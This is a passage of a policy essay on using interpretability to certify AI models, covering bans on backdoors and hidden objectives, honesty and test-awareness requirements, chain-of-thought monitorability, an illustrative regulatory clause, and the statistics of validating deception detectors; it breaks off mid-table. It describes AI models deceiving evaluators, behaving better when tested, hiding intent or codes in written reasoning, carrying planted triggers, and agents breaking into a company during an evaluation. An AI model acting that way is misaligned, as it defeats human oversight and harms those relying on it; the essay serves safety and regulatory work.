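Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, write mainly about private auditors, insurers and corporate customers. They want developers to design models that can be inspected, with tamper-proof logs that link each output to the computations behind it. A certifier could then repeat a standard test on every new version, and an insurer could examine how robust the safety mechanisms are. They also warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive accounts of how a model works that fail under scrutiny.

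*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) proposes that regulators require empirical evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, instead of assuming that a view of the internals is enough. The paper's results are a reason for caution, because its methods failed to correct a language model's errors even though the model's internal representations were nearly perfect.

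The most detailed design is a voluntary pilot that Seth and Sankarapu propose. The developer claims that the model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing detailed help with making a biological weapon. It then supplies three pieces of internal evidence:

- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal
- an experiment that identifies the components whose removal makes refusals drop
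- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training and not before

Seth and Sankarapu ask for three pieces of evidence, partly because a developer could train a model to satisfy any one of them. An independent party sets minimum scores in advance, which the developer cannot negotiate down. An outside verifier then tries to reproduce all three pieces of evidence in a secure computing environment that keeps the weights sealed, and publishes the result even if the attempt fails.

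This is close to compliance-based assurance, except that it is voluntary. But it suits claims about what a model reliably does, and "This model has no hidden objective" is a claim about what a model lacks, so there is no mechanism to read with the probe or remove in the experiment. A regulator would need to word the requirements for such claims differently.

### Six candidate requirements

| Requirement | Property of | Harm it bears on | Effect on present risk assessment |
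|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks specified hazardous knowledge | Weights | Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Replaces most tests of refusals for the listed knowledge |
| It has no hidden trigger or concealed objective | Weights | Sabotage, loss of control | Replaces the argument that training has not produced dangerous goals |
| Its assertions match what it represents as true | Activations on given inputs | Deception of users and evaluators | Shortens honesty tests and checks on the model's own reports |
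| It acts the same whether or not it recognises a test | Activations on given inputs | Any harm that a behavioural test might miss | Shortens work on disguising tests; justifies a smaller safety margin |
| Its written reasoning reveals its intentions | Activations on given inputs, plus the model's design | Harmful actions that a monitor might miss | Shortens the evaluation of monitoring as a safeguard |
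| Its developer did not use a forbidden training practice | Training process | Concealment learned in training | Replaces the developer's unaudited account of its training |

An inspector who measures activations on a sample of inputs has to infer what they would be on other inputs, but properties of the weights are the same for every input. Properties of the training process are historical facts, so an inspector can check them from records without interpretability methods.

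### Hazardous knowledge

A regulator could keep a confidential list of dangerous facts and procedures and require that recovering any of them from a model's weights take at least as much effort as training a similar model without that information to produce it. A model that contains a listed procedure but refuses to give it would fail. Refusals offer little protection once somebody has the weights, because a small amount of further training can often remove them.

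The inspector would search the weights for each item, then try to restore it with a little more training. The inspector would compare the effort this takes with the effort needed to teach the item to a reference model whose training data never contained it. The requirement would matter most for models whose weights are public or at risk of theft. A developer that passed could stop testing whether users can persuade the model to share the listed items.

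The regulator would still have to assess the model's other capabilities, because a strong model might work out a missing step from ordinary chemistry or find it with a search tool. A longer list would block more of these routes, but it would also remove knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need.

### Hidden triggers and concealed objectives

A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is an input that switches on behaviour the model does not otherwise show. For example, a code phrase might make a programming assistant insert a security flaw. A concealed objective can influence many decisions without a trigger. A regulator could cover both by requiring that the weights contain no learned mechanism that would, on any input, make the model work towards an undisclosed outcome that its published specification does not authorise.

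The words "on any input" make this a property of the weights. If nobody types the code phrase during the inspection, the activations may show nothing unusual. The evidence would come from searching the weights with a method that had already found planted triggers and objectives in reference models. The specification would also have to be fairly precise, because almost anything would count as authorised if it were only "be helpful".

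*Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), China's national standard for generative AI services, already requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. The clause sets no interval, detection method or acceptance limit. The standard is more exact about outputs, requiring at least 90% of sampled content to be free of 31 listed risks.

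Anthropic recommends that developers whose models can automate research argue that training has not given the models dangerous goals. A certificate that a model has no objective of its own could replace that argument. It would also shorten tests of propensities such as power-seeking. It would not cover accidents, because such a model can still misunderstand an instruction and delete the wrong files.

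### Assertions and beliefs

A regulator could require that when a model asserts something as fact in a covered setting, its activations do not represent it as false. Covered settings would exclude fiction and bluffing games. An inspector would record the model's activations during a sample of conversations and compare them with its assertions.

"Represents as false" needs a precise definition. *Caught in the Act* (2025) describes training a simple probe to detect deception, removing from the activations the pattern the probe relied on, and training new probes on what was left. Repeating this revealed several distinct patterns related to deception. A regulator would have to specify which of them count, because a model could pass on one and fail on another.

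The requirement would protect users, and also developers who ask a model to report on its own work. If a coding model said it had run all the tests, a developer could spend less time checking. But the rule would require sincerity, not accuracy. A model that internally represented an unsafe bridge design as safe could call it safe and still comply, and so could one that misled people with carefully chosen truths. Developers might also comply more easily by training a model not to form a view on awkward questions.

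### Behaviour under test

Some models recognise when they are being tested, so a regulator could require that changing only a model's internal representation of being tested does not change how often it takes certain harmful actions. An inspector would run the same input twice, once suppressing that representation and once strengthening it, and compare the model's actions.

This requirement would make the results of every behavioural test more credible, though it would not replace any of them. A certificate would achieve much of what companies are meant to do under the EU Code of Practice to stop models from deceiving their evaluators, and it would justify a smaller safety margin for errors in testing. This is probably the most useful of the six requirements for a regulator that intends to keep risk management.

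### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers can have another model read it and raise an alarm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

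The design of nearly all frontier models gives a technical reason to expect the text to be informative. These models are transformers, in which information moves from earlier layers to later ones. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that writing text is the only way to get a result from a later layer back to an earlier one. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text.

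That could change. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship, and that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models. Press reports suggest that Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which can do more reasoning without writing it down, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

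A regulator could require that whenever the model sets out to take a listed harmful action, its written reasoning makes this clear enough for a specified monitor to detect. Davies and Bearman divide the problem into five conditions: the model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, people must be able to read that reasoning, it must reflect the model's actual computation, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and the monitor must do better with the reasoning than without it.

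Whether the text reflects the computation is the hardest of these to test from outside, because it can fail to do so in three ways:

- The model may invent reasons for an answer it has already reached. Testers can plant a hint that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need to write the text, even though the words do not describe what it is computing. Testers can alter the text and see whether performance falls as expected.
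- The choice of words may carry a hidden code. Testers can paraphrase the text and see whether performance drops.

With reliable measurements of internals, an inspector could compare the text with the intention in the activations, a more direct check than any of these tests.

Davies and Bearman ask developers to publish indicators rather than meet a limit. They acknowledge that this approach is weak, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway. A limit could have blocked the release, but it would also burden developers with keeping reasoning readable. Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this burden the "monitorability tax" in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. If unreadable designs turn out to be much cheaper or more capable, a limit in one country would put its developers at a disadvantage unless other countries adopted it too.

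### Training records

The last candidate is a ban on a training practice, such as rewarding or penalising a model for the content of its written reasoning in any training run that contributed to its weights. Davies and Bearman explain that penalising particular content pressures a model to hide bad intentions without changing its underlying behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by an OpenAI researcher, describes a colleague's work suggesting the same effect when a monitor's verdicts serve as a training reward. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers to prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal, and a regulator could make that preference a binding rule.

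An auditor would need the training code, the data and the logs of what the developer rewarded. The auditor could also pick a stretch of training at random, rerun it and check that the resulting weights roughly match the recorded ones.

China already audits part of the training process. Under its standard, a provider must sample each data source before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The recommended assessment has a pass/fail result. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, describes a related Chinese standard that requires providers to attach source information to every training sample. An auditor can check compliance with these rules without understanding the model.

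Such records are reliable only if the developer is honest, as PIP's file on its breast implants showed. Testing the finished product would not expose a false record, because checks on public AI products do not reveal a model's training history (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). Remote attestation would let an outsider confirm which models and data went into a system, but *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) lists it as an open problem. Training might also shape written reasoning indirectly, even if nobody rewards its content. A clean record would therefore support a measurement of the written reasoning but could not replace one.

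### An illustrative clause

The following text is an illustration that no regulator has proposed, and its numbers are placeholders. It covers behaviour under test, the closest AI counterpart to a car's defeat device.

> *Illustrative clause: test-dependent safety*
>
> 1. *Scope.* This clause applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to any model trained mainly on the outputs of such a model. It applies as soon as the developer gives the model access to tools, inside or outside the company. A certificate covers one set of weights, together with the tools, permissions and standing instructions that it lists.
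> 2. *Definition.* A model has test-dependent safety if it takes the actions in Schedule A less often when it internally represents its situation as a test than when it does not. Schedule A includes disabling a monitor, copying the model's weights without permission and hiding a known error from the operator. This definition has no exceptions.
> 3. *Reference method.* The inspector uses Method T, version 1, with the settings in Schedule B. The inspector runs each input twice in an isolated copy of the system, once suppressing the representation of being tested and once strengthening it. The result is valid only if Method T has found the fault in the regulator's reference models within the past six months.
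> 4. *Acceptance limit.* Let h₀ be the share of inputs on which the model takes a Schedule A action with the representation suppressed, and h₁ the share with it strengthened. The model passes if h₀ − h₁ is 0.001 or less.
> 5. *Sampling of inputs.* The inspector draws half of the inputs at random from the past 90 days of use, or from a predecessor's use if the model is new. The inspector writes the other half to give the model opportunities for Schedule A actions. The developer does not choose the inputs or learn which ones the inspector will use. Schedule C sets the number.
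> 6. *Events that void the certificate.* The certificate does not cover a copy whose weights anyone has changed, including by fine-tuning. It lapses after twelve months, or earlier if the developer changes the standing instructions or adds a tool, a permission or a long-term memory that it does not list.
> 7. *Consequence of failure.* The developer may not release a model that fails, and must remove its access to tools within 24 hours. Before a new inspection, the developer must state what it has changed. The inspector then uses new inputs and a second method as well as Method T. The inspector publishes every result.

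### What goes wrong if the wording is vague

A threshold based on the number of training operations is crude but easy to check, whereas developers would argue about which models count as "advanced AI models". A developer could get under the threshold by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, so the clause covers those models too. A rule that applied only on release would miss models that do damage earlier, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

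If the definition only forbade models to deceive their evaluators, developers could choose whichever of the patterns in *Caught in the Act* let their models pass. The rule might also prohibit harmless behaviour, such as a model remarking that a question looks like a test, so the clause lists the actions that count. An exception for "security reasons" would probably cause as much trouble as the engine-protection exception that Volkswagen relied on.

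In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured what can happen when nobody specifies the reference method. The study used GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model, and one well-known task, completing a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Mahale ran software that looks for the part of the network responsible for a behaviour, using 15,840 combinations of settings drawn from published work. Of these, 7,561 produced an explanation, and Mahale converted each explanation into the kind of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act.

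Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers and the next most common to its late layers, so two competent inspectors could easily have contradicted each other. Mahale proposes that a regulator accept such evidence only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of defensible combinations that give the most common statement and α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. Even with α at 20%, π* would have to be at least 80%, and it was 41.1%. Standardising the most influential setting still left 59.4% of pairs in disagreement. The study covers only one model and one task, but it is a good reason to fix all the settings in a schedule. Fixing them makes inspectors agree without making them right, so the clause also requires the method to find the fault in reference models.

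Davies and Bearman leave the choice of evaluation to developers so that they can use the best one available and have less scope for gaming. That makes sense for disclosure, but under a pass/fail rule a developer could try several methods and submit the one its model passes. Numbered versions are a compromise because the regulator can replace Method T when a better method appears, and all developers have to switch at the same time.

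An acceptance limit of "no material difference" would let the developer decide what is material. Suppose a model takes a listed action on 14 of 10,000 inputs with the representation suppressed and on 2 with it strengthened. The difference is 0.0012, so the model fails. Its developer might call 12 extra actions immaterial, but there would be 1,200 in a million similar tasks. Schedule C would have to require enough inputs to distinguish so small a difference from chance. However the clause is worded, a model that takes harmful actions on 5% of inputs in both conditions would pass, so the regulator would still need a separate limit on the harmful actions themselves.

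If the clause did not specify how to sample inputs, a developer could offer the ones on which its model behaves well, or train the model on a published set of inputs. The recommended assessment for China's training-data rule has the assessor pick at least 10% of the provider's records at random. Random selection helps, but the sample would miss any data source that the provider never recorded. Drawing inputs from actual use would avoid that problem, but the inspector would then be handling customers' private conversations.

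China's standard also calls for a new internal assessment after "important" updates, which leaves much of the decision to the provider. Under the illustrative clause, by contrast, any change to the weights ends the coverage, so thousands of copies that customers have fine-tuned would each need a new inspection. A regulator could reasonably allow a shorter inspection for kinds of fine-tuning that have never disturbed the property in reference models. It should be less flexible when a model gains new tools, because passing an inspection when it could only write text is weak evidence of what the model will do with access to a command line.

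The Chinese clause on backdoors directs providers that find one to handle it "in a timely manner", for example by fine-tuning. A developer could fine-tune until the detector stopped finding anything, but the fault might still be there, undetected. The illustrative clause therefore adds a second method after a failure. Publishing every result also matters, because a developer that could keep failures private might resubmit a faulty model until it passed by luck.

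## How accurate would the measurement have to be?

Measuring instruments miss some faults and give false alarms about others. Before blocking a model because of a measurement, a regulator would need to know how often each error occurs and whether those rates would hold once developers had a financial stake in the result. Drug regulators have long dealt with errors in laboratory tests, so their rules are a useful place to start.

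### What a drug laboratory has to prove about its tests

A drug maker must validate a test of its product before the results count. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Q2(R2) Guideline on validation of analytical procedures* (2023) sets out how. The laboratory first writes down the test's purpose, the aspects of its performance to check, and what results would be good enough. It then runs the test on reference materials, which are samples with known contents. A test for AI would use reference models instead.

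| Requirement | For a drug test | For a method that reads a model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | The test responds to the substance and not to close chemical relatives | The method flags models with a hidden objective and not sound models that resemble them, such as one trained to write spy fiction |
| Accuracy | The result matches the known amount, for example in three repeats at each of three concentrations | The measured share of insincere assertions matches the share that researchers planted |
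| Precision | Repeated tests agree across days, analysts and equipment | Inspectors get the same result with different samples of inputs, staff and computers |
| Detection limit | The signal from the smallest detectable amount is about three times the background noise | The weakest or rarest detectable flaw stands out from the readings of sound models |
| Range | The test works over a stated span of amounts that includes the acceptance limit | The method works over a stated span of flaw strengths that includes the acceptance limit |
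| Robustness | Small, deliberate changes in the settings do not upset the result | Small changes in the settings do not change the verdict |

Mahale's experiment with GPT-2 small, in which different settings produced different explanations of the same behaviour, is an example of poor robustness.

A laboratory does not have to prove all of this for every test. A test that identifies a substance normally needs only specificity. A limit test, which shows only that an impurity is below a set amount, also needs a detection limit. A test that reports an amount needs accuracy, precision and a range.

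An inspector enforcing a ban on hidden objectives would run something like a limit test, which could show at most that any hidden objective is too weak or too rare for the method to detect. A rule about the gap between what a model represents as true and what it outputs would require measuring an amount, such as the share of assertions affected, so its method would have to meet the longer list of requirements.

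The guideline also covers instruments that infer one value from many readings, such as a spectrum of light. The laboratory tunes the formula on one set of samples and validates it on an independent set. The laboratory usually gets the true values from a reference procedure that performs at least as well as the new one. A probe is the same kind of instrument, since it infers one fact from thousands of activations. But nobody has such a procedure for finding hidden objectives, so researchers know the right answer only for flaws they planted themselves.

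Researchers also have no equivalent of the chemist's blank, a sample without the impurity, because nobody can prepare a large model that is known to have no hidden objective. When a method flags a supposedly sound model, they may therefore be unable to tell whether the model has a hidden objective or the result is a false alarm.

If one test is not specific enough, the guideline calls for another, ideally one based on a different principle. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post that applies similar ideas to AI, proposes running behavioural tests and internal methods on the same model and studying the cases where they disagree.

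### What a pass or a flag would mean

Suppose a method catches 95% of flawed models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, and 5% of all models are flawed. Of 10,000 models, 500 are flawed, and the method flags 475 of them and misses 25. It also flags 95 of the 9,500 sound models. A flagged model is therefore flawed with probability 475/570, or 83%, and a model that passes is flawed with probability 25/9,430, or 0.27%.

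In general, if p is the share of models that are flawed, s the share of flawed models that the method catches, and f the share of sound models that it flags, then

P(flawed | flag) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

P(flawed | pass) = (1 − s)p / ((1 − s)p + (1 − f)(1 − p))

With s at 95% and f at 1%, the results depend heavily on p:

| Share of models that are flawed | Chance that a flagged model is flawed | Chance that a passed model is flawed |
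|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 83% | 0.27% |
| 20% | 96% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 99% | 4.8% |

Nobody knows which row describes frontier models. In every row, a pass reduces the odds that a model is flawed to about a twentieth of what they were before the test, but the regulator has to estimate those earlier odds. Even a strict pass/fail rule would therefore depend on a judgment about risk.

In the first row, a flag is right about half the time, which makes it weak grounds for banning a model but a very good reason to test it again. If a second method had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 99% of the models that both methods flagged would be flawed. But a regulator that failed only those models would catch 90% of the flawed ones. If it failed every model that either method flagged, it would catch 99.75% of the flawed ones but also fail about 2% of sound models.

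Independence is the difficult part. Two methods that read the same activations in similar ways would probably miss some of the same flaws.

These error rates might be tolerable, depending on what a flawed model does after release. If inspectors examined 40 new models a year and 5% were flawed, they would miss a flawed model about once in ten years. Wasil and colleagues give an illustrative threshold of 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control. A model that passes in the 5% row has a 1 in 377 chance of being flawed. Even if sound models never escaped, the threshold would be met only if fewer than about 1 in 265 flawed models did. The measurement provides no evidence about how often flawed models escape.

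### How many reference models it would take

The 95% detection rate would also have to be established by testing. Suppose researchers try the method on n flawed reference models and it detects them all. If its true detection rate were only 95%, the chance of this result would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So detecting all of 59 flawed models would show, with 95% confidence, that the method detects at least 95% of them in general. The number of models needed rises to 299 for a detection rate of 99%, and to 2,995 for 99.9%.

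The same reasoning rules out proving aircraft software by testing alone. The numbers here are far smaller, but the trial is still demanding. If the method missed one model, researchers would need 93 in total to show 95% detection. A method that caught exactly 95% would get through 59 models without a miss only about one time in 20. To have an 80% chance of passing all 59, a method would have to catch about 99.6%. Showing that the method flags no more than 1% of sound models would take another 299 sound models, none of them flagged.

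*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 language models, each with a planted behaviour, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to admit it. That would be almost enough models if they were independent, but they cover only 14 different behaviours, with four versions of each, all made from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. A method that misses one version of a behaviour may well miss the others. If only the 14 behaviours count as independent, catching them all would show a detection rate of at least 81%.

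The researchers also used 12 of the models, covering six behaviours, to develop their auditing tools. Drug laboratories may not validate a formula on the samples they used to tune it. Under that rule only eight behaviours would remain, and a clean run on those would show just 69%. (None of this is a fault in the collection, which is meant for comparing auditing tools, not for certifying one.)

Making each specimen takes a lot of work. To plant one behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model either on 3,000 conversations that displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, and checked in 50 scenarios that it still behaved as intended. *Calibrating alignment evals* warns that doing this repeatedly with frontier models would be expensive. It also recommends planting each flaw at several strengths,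 such as flattery in 5% to 50% of responses, to find the weakest form that a test can detect. Showing 95% detection separately at five strengths would take 295 models for flattery alone.

More money would buy more specimens, but it wouldn't make them independent of one another. Models that share a base, a training recipe and a team of designers tend to have similar flaws, and no set will include a flaw that nobody thought to plant. A regulator would probably need specimens from several laboratories that use different base models and methods.

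Another laboratory should also repeat the trial, as drug regulators expect when they standardise a test. This is rare in AI safety research. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central claim, although with so few papers the true share could be as high as 27.8%.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers who plant an objective in a model have no guarantee that it resembles one that arises unintentionally in training, whereas a chemist who adds NDMA to a tablet knows that it is the same molecule that a faulty manufacturing process produces.

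Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained towards narrow aims. It compared each model's activations with those of the original model on text unrelated to the aim. The differences were clear enough for an automated investigator to work out what the extra training was about. The paper calls these traces "artificially strong" because realistic training uses varied data and would leave much weaker and more scattered signals.

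The paper recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, but the rest of the training method still matters. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. A measured detection rate may therefore reflect how researchers trained the test models as much as how good the detection method is.

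A planted flaw may also differ in kind from the flaw the detector is meant to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something, as a poker player does by bluffing. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice does mislead Alice, but it is probably just responding to a trigger, as an opossum does when it plays dead. A detector that works on this triggered behavior may not work on strategic deception.

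A model prompted to deceive may instead be playing a role, or the prompt may have changed what it believes, in which case its false statement is sincere.

Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, considered several ways around these problems and found none sufficient:

- Researchers can label a model as deceptive when its written reasoning reveals a plan to deceive. The resulting examples cannot show whether a detector works on models that do not write their plans down.
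- They can train a model to hold a false belief and conceal it. The better it conceals the belief, the harder it is to confirm that the training worked.
- They can look for deception in ordinary use. Such cases have more possible explanations, and in late 2025 the three researchers thought it quite possible that current models did not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

They conclude only that a detector developed on simple cases might well work on strategic deception, and that nobody can yet test whether it does. This matters because a regulator would need strong evidence before stopping a release over a reading that the model's behaviour did not confirm.

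The wording of a rule can avoid part of the problem. The paper mentions, as a possible practical approach, measuring whether a model's behaviour changes as the signs of a test become more obvious. This is close to the illustrative clause on test-dependent safety, which treats a reflex that makes a model behave better during tests as much a fault as a deliberate plan. A model with a planted reflex is therefore a valid example of the fault. Rewording a ban on hidden objectives would not remove the difficulty, because such a ban depends on what the model is trying to achieve.

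### Errors per response and errors per model

Many detectors score individual responses, and an error rate per response is very different from an error rate per model. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest responses, it will produce 10,000 false flags for an entirely honest model that gives a million responses. If 100 of the million were deceptive and the detector caught 95 of them, fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct.

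A regulator therefore could not fail a model for a single flag. If the false alarms were independent, a sound model would have a 37% chance of producing 100 responses without a flag, and almost no chance of producing 1,000 without one. The inspector would have to count the flags and compare the total with what sound models normally produce.

The drug guideline has a formula for the smallest amount that such a comparison can detect:

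detection limit = 3.3σ / S

Here σ is the variation in readings when the substance is absent, and S is how much the reading rises for each unit of it. Suppose the share of responses flagged averages 1% among sound models and varies between them with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Each response that changes from honest to deceptive raises the expected number of flags by 0.95 − 0.01, or 0.94. The detection limit is then 3.3 × 0.1% / 0.94, or about 0.35% of responses. A model that deceived its users 3,000 times in a million responses would fall below this limit. Testing more responses would not lower the limit, because the variation comes from differences between sound models.

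A large number of responses does not make up for a small number of models. A million responses from one flawed model show how well the detector works on that model, but that model still counts as only one of the 59.

The illustrative clause compares each model with itself, so differences between models don't affect the result, but chance still can. In the earlier example of 14 harmful actions against 2 in 10,000 inputs, the standard error of the difference is about √(14 + 2), or 4. The model exceeded the limit by only 2 actions, so it could easily have failed by bad luck. With a million inputs and the same rates, the difference would be 1,200 against a limit of 1,000, with a standard error of 40. The model would then exceed the limit by five standard errors, which would be convincing.

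### What changes when developers need to pass

All these calculations assume that nobody is trying to influence the result. By Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for doing well on it. A certificate that a company needs before it can sell a model is a large reward, as an emissions certificate was for Volkswagen. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor unreliable.

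*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with a developer whose training ideas produce a sound model only 10% of the time. The developer has a test that 90% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones pass. If the developer keeps the test until the end of training and discards every model that fails, a model that passes is sound with probability

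(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If the model is instead trained partly to pass the test, the post puts the probability at about 10%, the same as with no test. The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is, as the post says, a judgment, and it depends on the assumption that very small changes are enough to make a failing model pass.

The 50% figure holds however many models the developer discards, as long as each new model has an independent chance of being sound. One reader objected that attempts are probably correlated. If sound training is hard, nearly all of a developer's ideas may fail, and repeated testing then mostly gives flawed models more chances to pass.

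The same thing happens if a developer keeps a flawed model and resubmits it with changes that leave the flaw in place. If the method catches 95% of flawed models and each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 14% after three versions and 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) after ten. If all developers could try ten times and 5% of models were flawed, the share of flawed models among those that passed would rise from 0.27% to 2.1%. Real versions of one model would resemble each other, which should lower the 40% figure, but a developer that learned from each failure could raise it.

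### Limits on resubmission and undisclosed tests

A regulator could limit the number of attempts. Allowing only one would be harsh, because 1% of sound models would fail permanently. If errors were independent, a second attempt would cut that to 0.01% but let nearly 10% of flawed models through. A better rule is to make the second attempt harder, as the illustrative clause does by adding another method. If the regulator relied on accuracy alone, each test would have to catch about 99.5% of flawed models to keep a flawed model's chance of passing within ten attempts to 5%. Demonstrating that accuracy would take nearly 600 independent specimens.

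The limit should apply to a model and everything derived from it, since otherwise a developer could restart the count by renaming a file. A developer that retrains from scratch has a better claim to a new count, though the objection about correlated attempts still applies.

None of this helps much if the developer can run the official test privately as often as it likes. The regulator could publish the method and its validation results but keep the inputs and some of the reference models secret. That would help only partly, because a company with the method can write its own inputs. The regulator might therefore also keep a second method secret and apply it to randomly chosen models.

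Navaie proposes a similar lottery for research, which would select the important safety claims that an independent team must check. A laboratory then could not steer its weaker claims away from scrutiny, and faking evidence would become riskier as the chance of selection rose. If a regulator selected one release in five at random, a developer whose models could pass only the public test would have an 89% chance of being selected at least once in ten releases. Navaie accepts that a well-resourced organisation might still produce convincing but hollow evidence.

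Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a method, and a company that fails a secret test will reasonably want to know why. The regulator could let a few independent experts examine the reserved method, and could publish it once a replacement is ready.

The regulator would also have to keep its measures out of training. Banning developers from training with the official method, or with similar methods, would be a loss if the method could have helped produce safer models. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the earlier forum post, points out that most training objectives already include things somewhat correlated with alignment, so there is no clear division between measures for training and measures for testing. The reply recommends training on some measures and holding others back, because a developer's ability to measure alignment depends on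 what it has not trained on. A regulator could follow this advice by reserving a few methods for testing and letting developers train on the rest.

Drug laboratories may have to validate a test again when they change it. A test of model internals would need to be validated again even if it stayed the same, because developers would keep changing the models, sometimes in response to the test. The reserved method would give some warning. If a growing share of the models that passed the official test failed the reserved one, the regulator would have good reason to stop relying on the official test.

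## Which internal properties can be measured now?

Researchers can read useful information from a model's activations, but the methods published so far do not find lies or hidden objectives reliably enough to be the sole basis for deciding whether a developer may release a model. Most work well on cases like those researchers used to build them, but much less well when the kind of lie, the training or the model changes.

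### Probes that look for lies

A probe for deception is usually just a weighted sum. At a chosen layer, the activations for each fragment of text form a list of several thousand numbers, h₁ to hₙ. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

To find the weights, researchers have the model produce honest and deceptive text, record the activations for both, and choose the weights that best separate the two. They then average the score over each response and flag the response if the average exceeds a threshold, usually set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

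In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using simple factual statements that the model processed under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at the 1% threshold.

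In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated this work at the UK's AI Security Institute. They found that the released code set the threshold from individual text fragments pooled across all the ordinary answers, whereas the original paper described averaging each answer first. With the threshold corrected, the detection rate on one of the original test sets fell from 96% to 73.2%, although the probe had not changed. A pass/fail rule would depend on this threshold, so a regulator would have to specify how to calculate it.

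Later work tested whether such probes also detect new kinds of lying. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in November 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, in seven sets. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes some of these sets. In one, a model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it falsely denies knowing the user's gender. In a third, it gives wrong answers to questions on biosecurity or hacking when the request looks harmful. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on lies that models were instructed to tell do little better than guessing on most of the seven sets.

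In the hardest set, models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama scores a random lie from this set above a random honest answer only 12% of the time, far below the 50% expected by chance. A probe trained the same way on a different layer ranks the answers well but still flags none of the lies at the usual threshold.

Al Zami and colleagues tested what probes respond to on this set. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowing the answer ranks a lie above an honest answer 92% of the time, without using any activations. The researchers therefore compared lies and honest denials that used the same words, "I do not know the answer." In this comparison, a probe direction built from dishonest role-play did no better than random directions on Llama.

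They also built a different direction using 60 questions that a model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. This result suggests that models represent whether they know an answer, and that researchers can sometimes read this. But when the researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each set, none of the six detectors they compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

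Some of these failures may be faults in the benchmark. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the Llama answers in the set about harmful requests, its classifications differed from 34% of the labels that marked an answer as a lie. The checking model may have been wrong too, but where the labels are wrong, even an accurate detector would score poorly.

### Were the test models lying?

As Smith and colleagues warned, a model that makes false statements may believe them or may be responding by reflex. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

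They therefore trained 13 new models from two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, using only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model believes the user is female but denies knowing it when asked. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form "allée", which suggests the belief affects more than its answers to direct questions.

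They compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe like Apollo's | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
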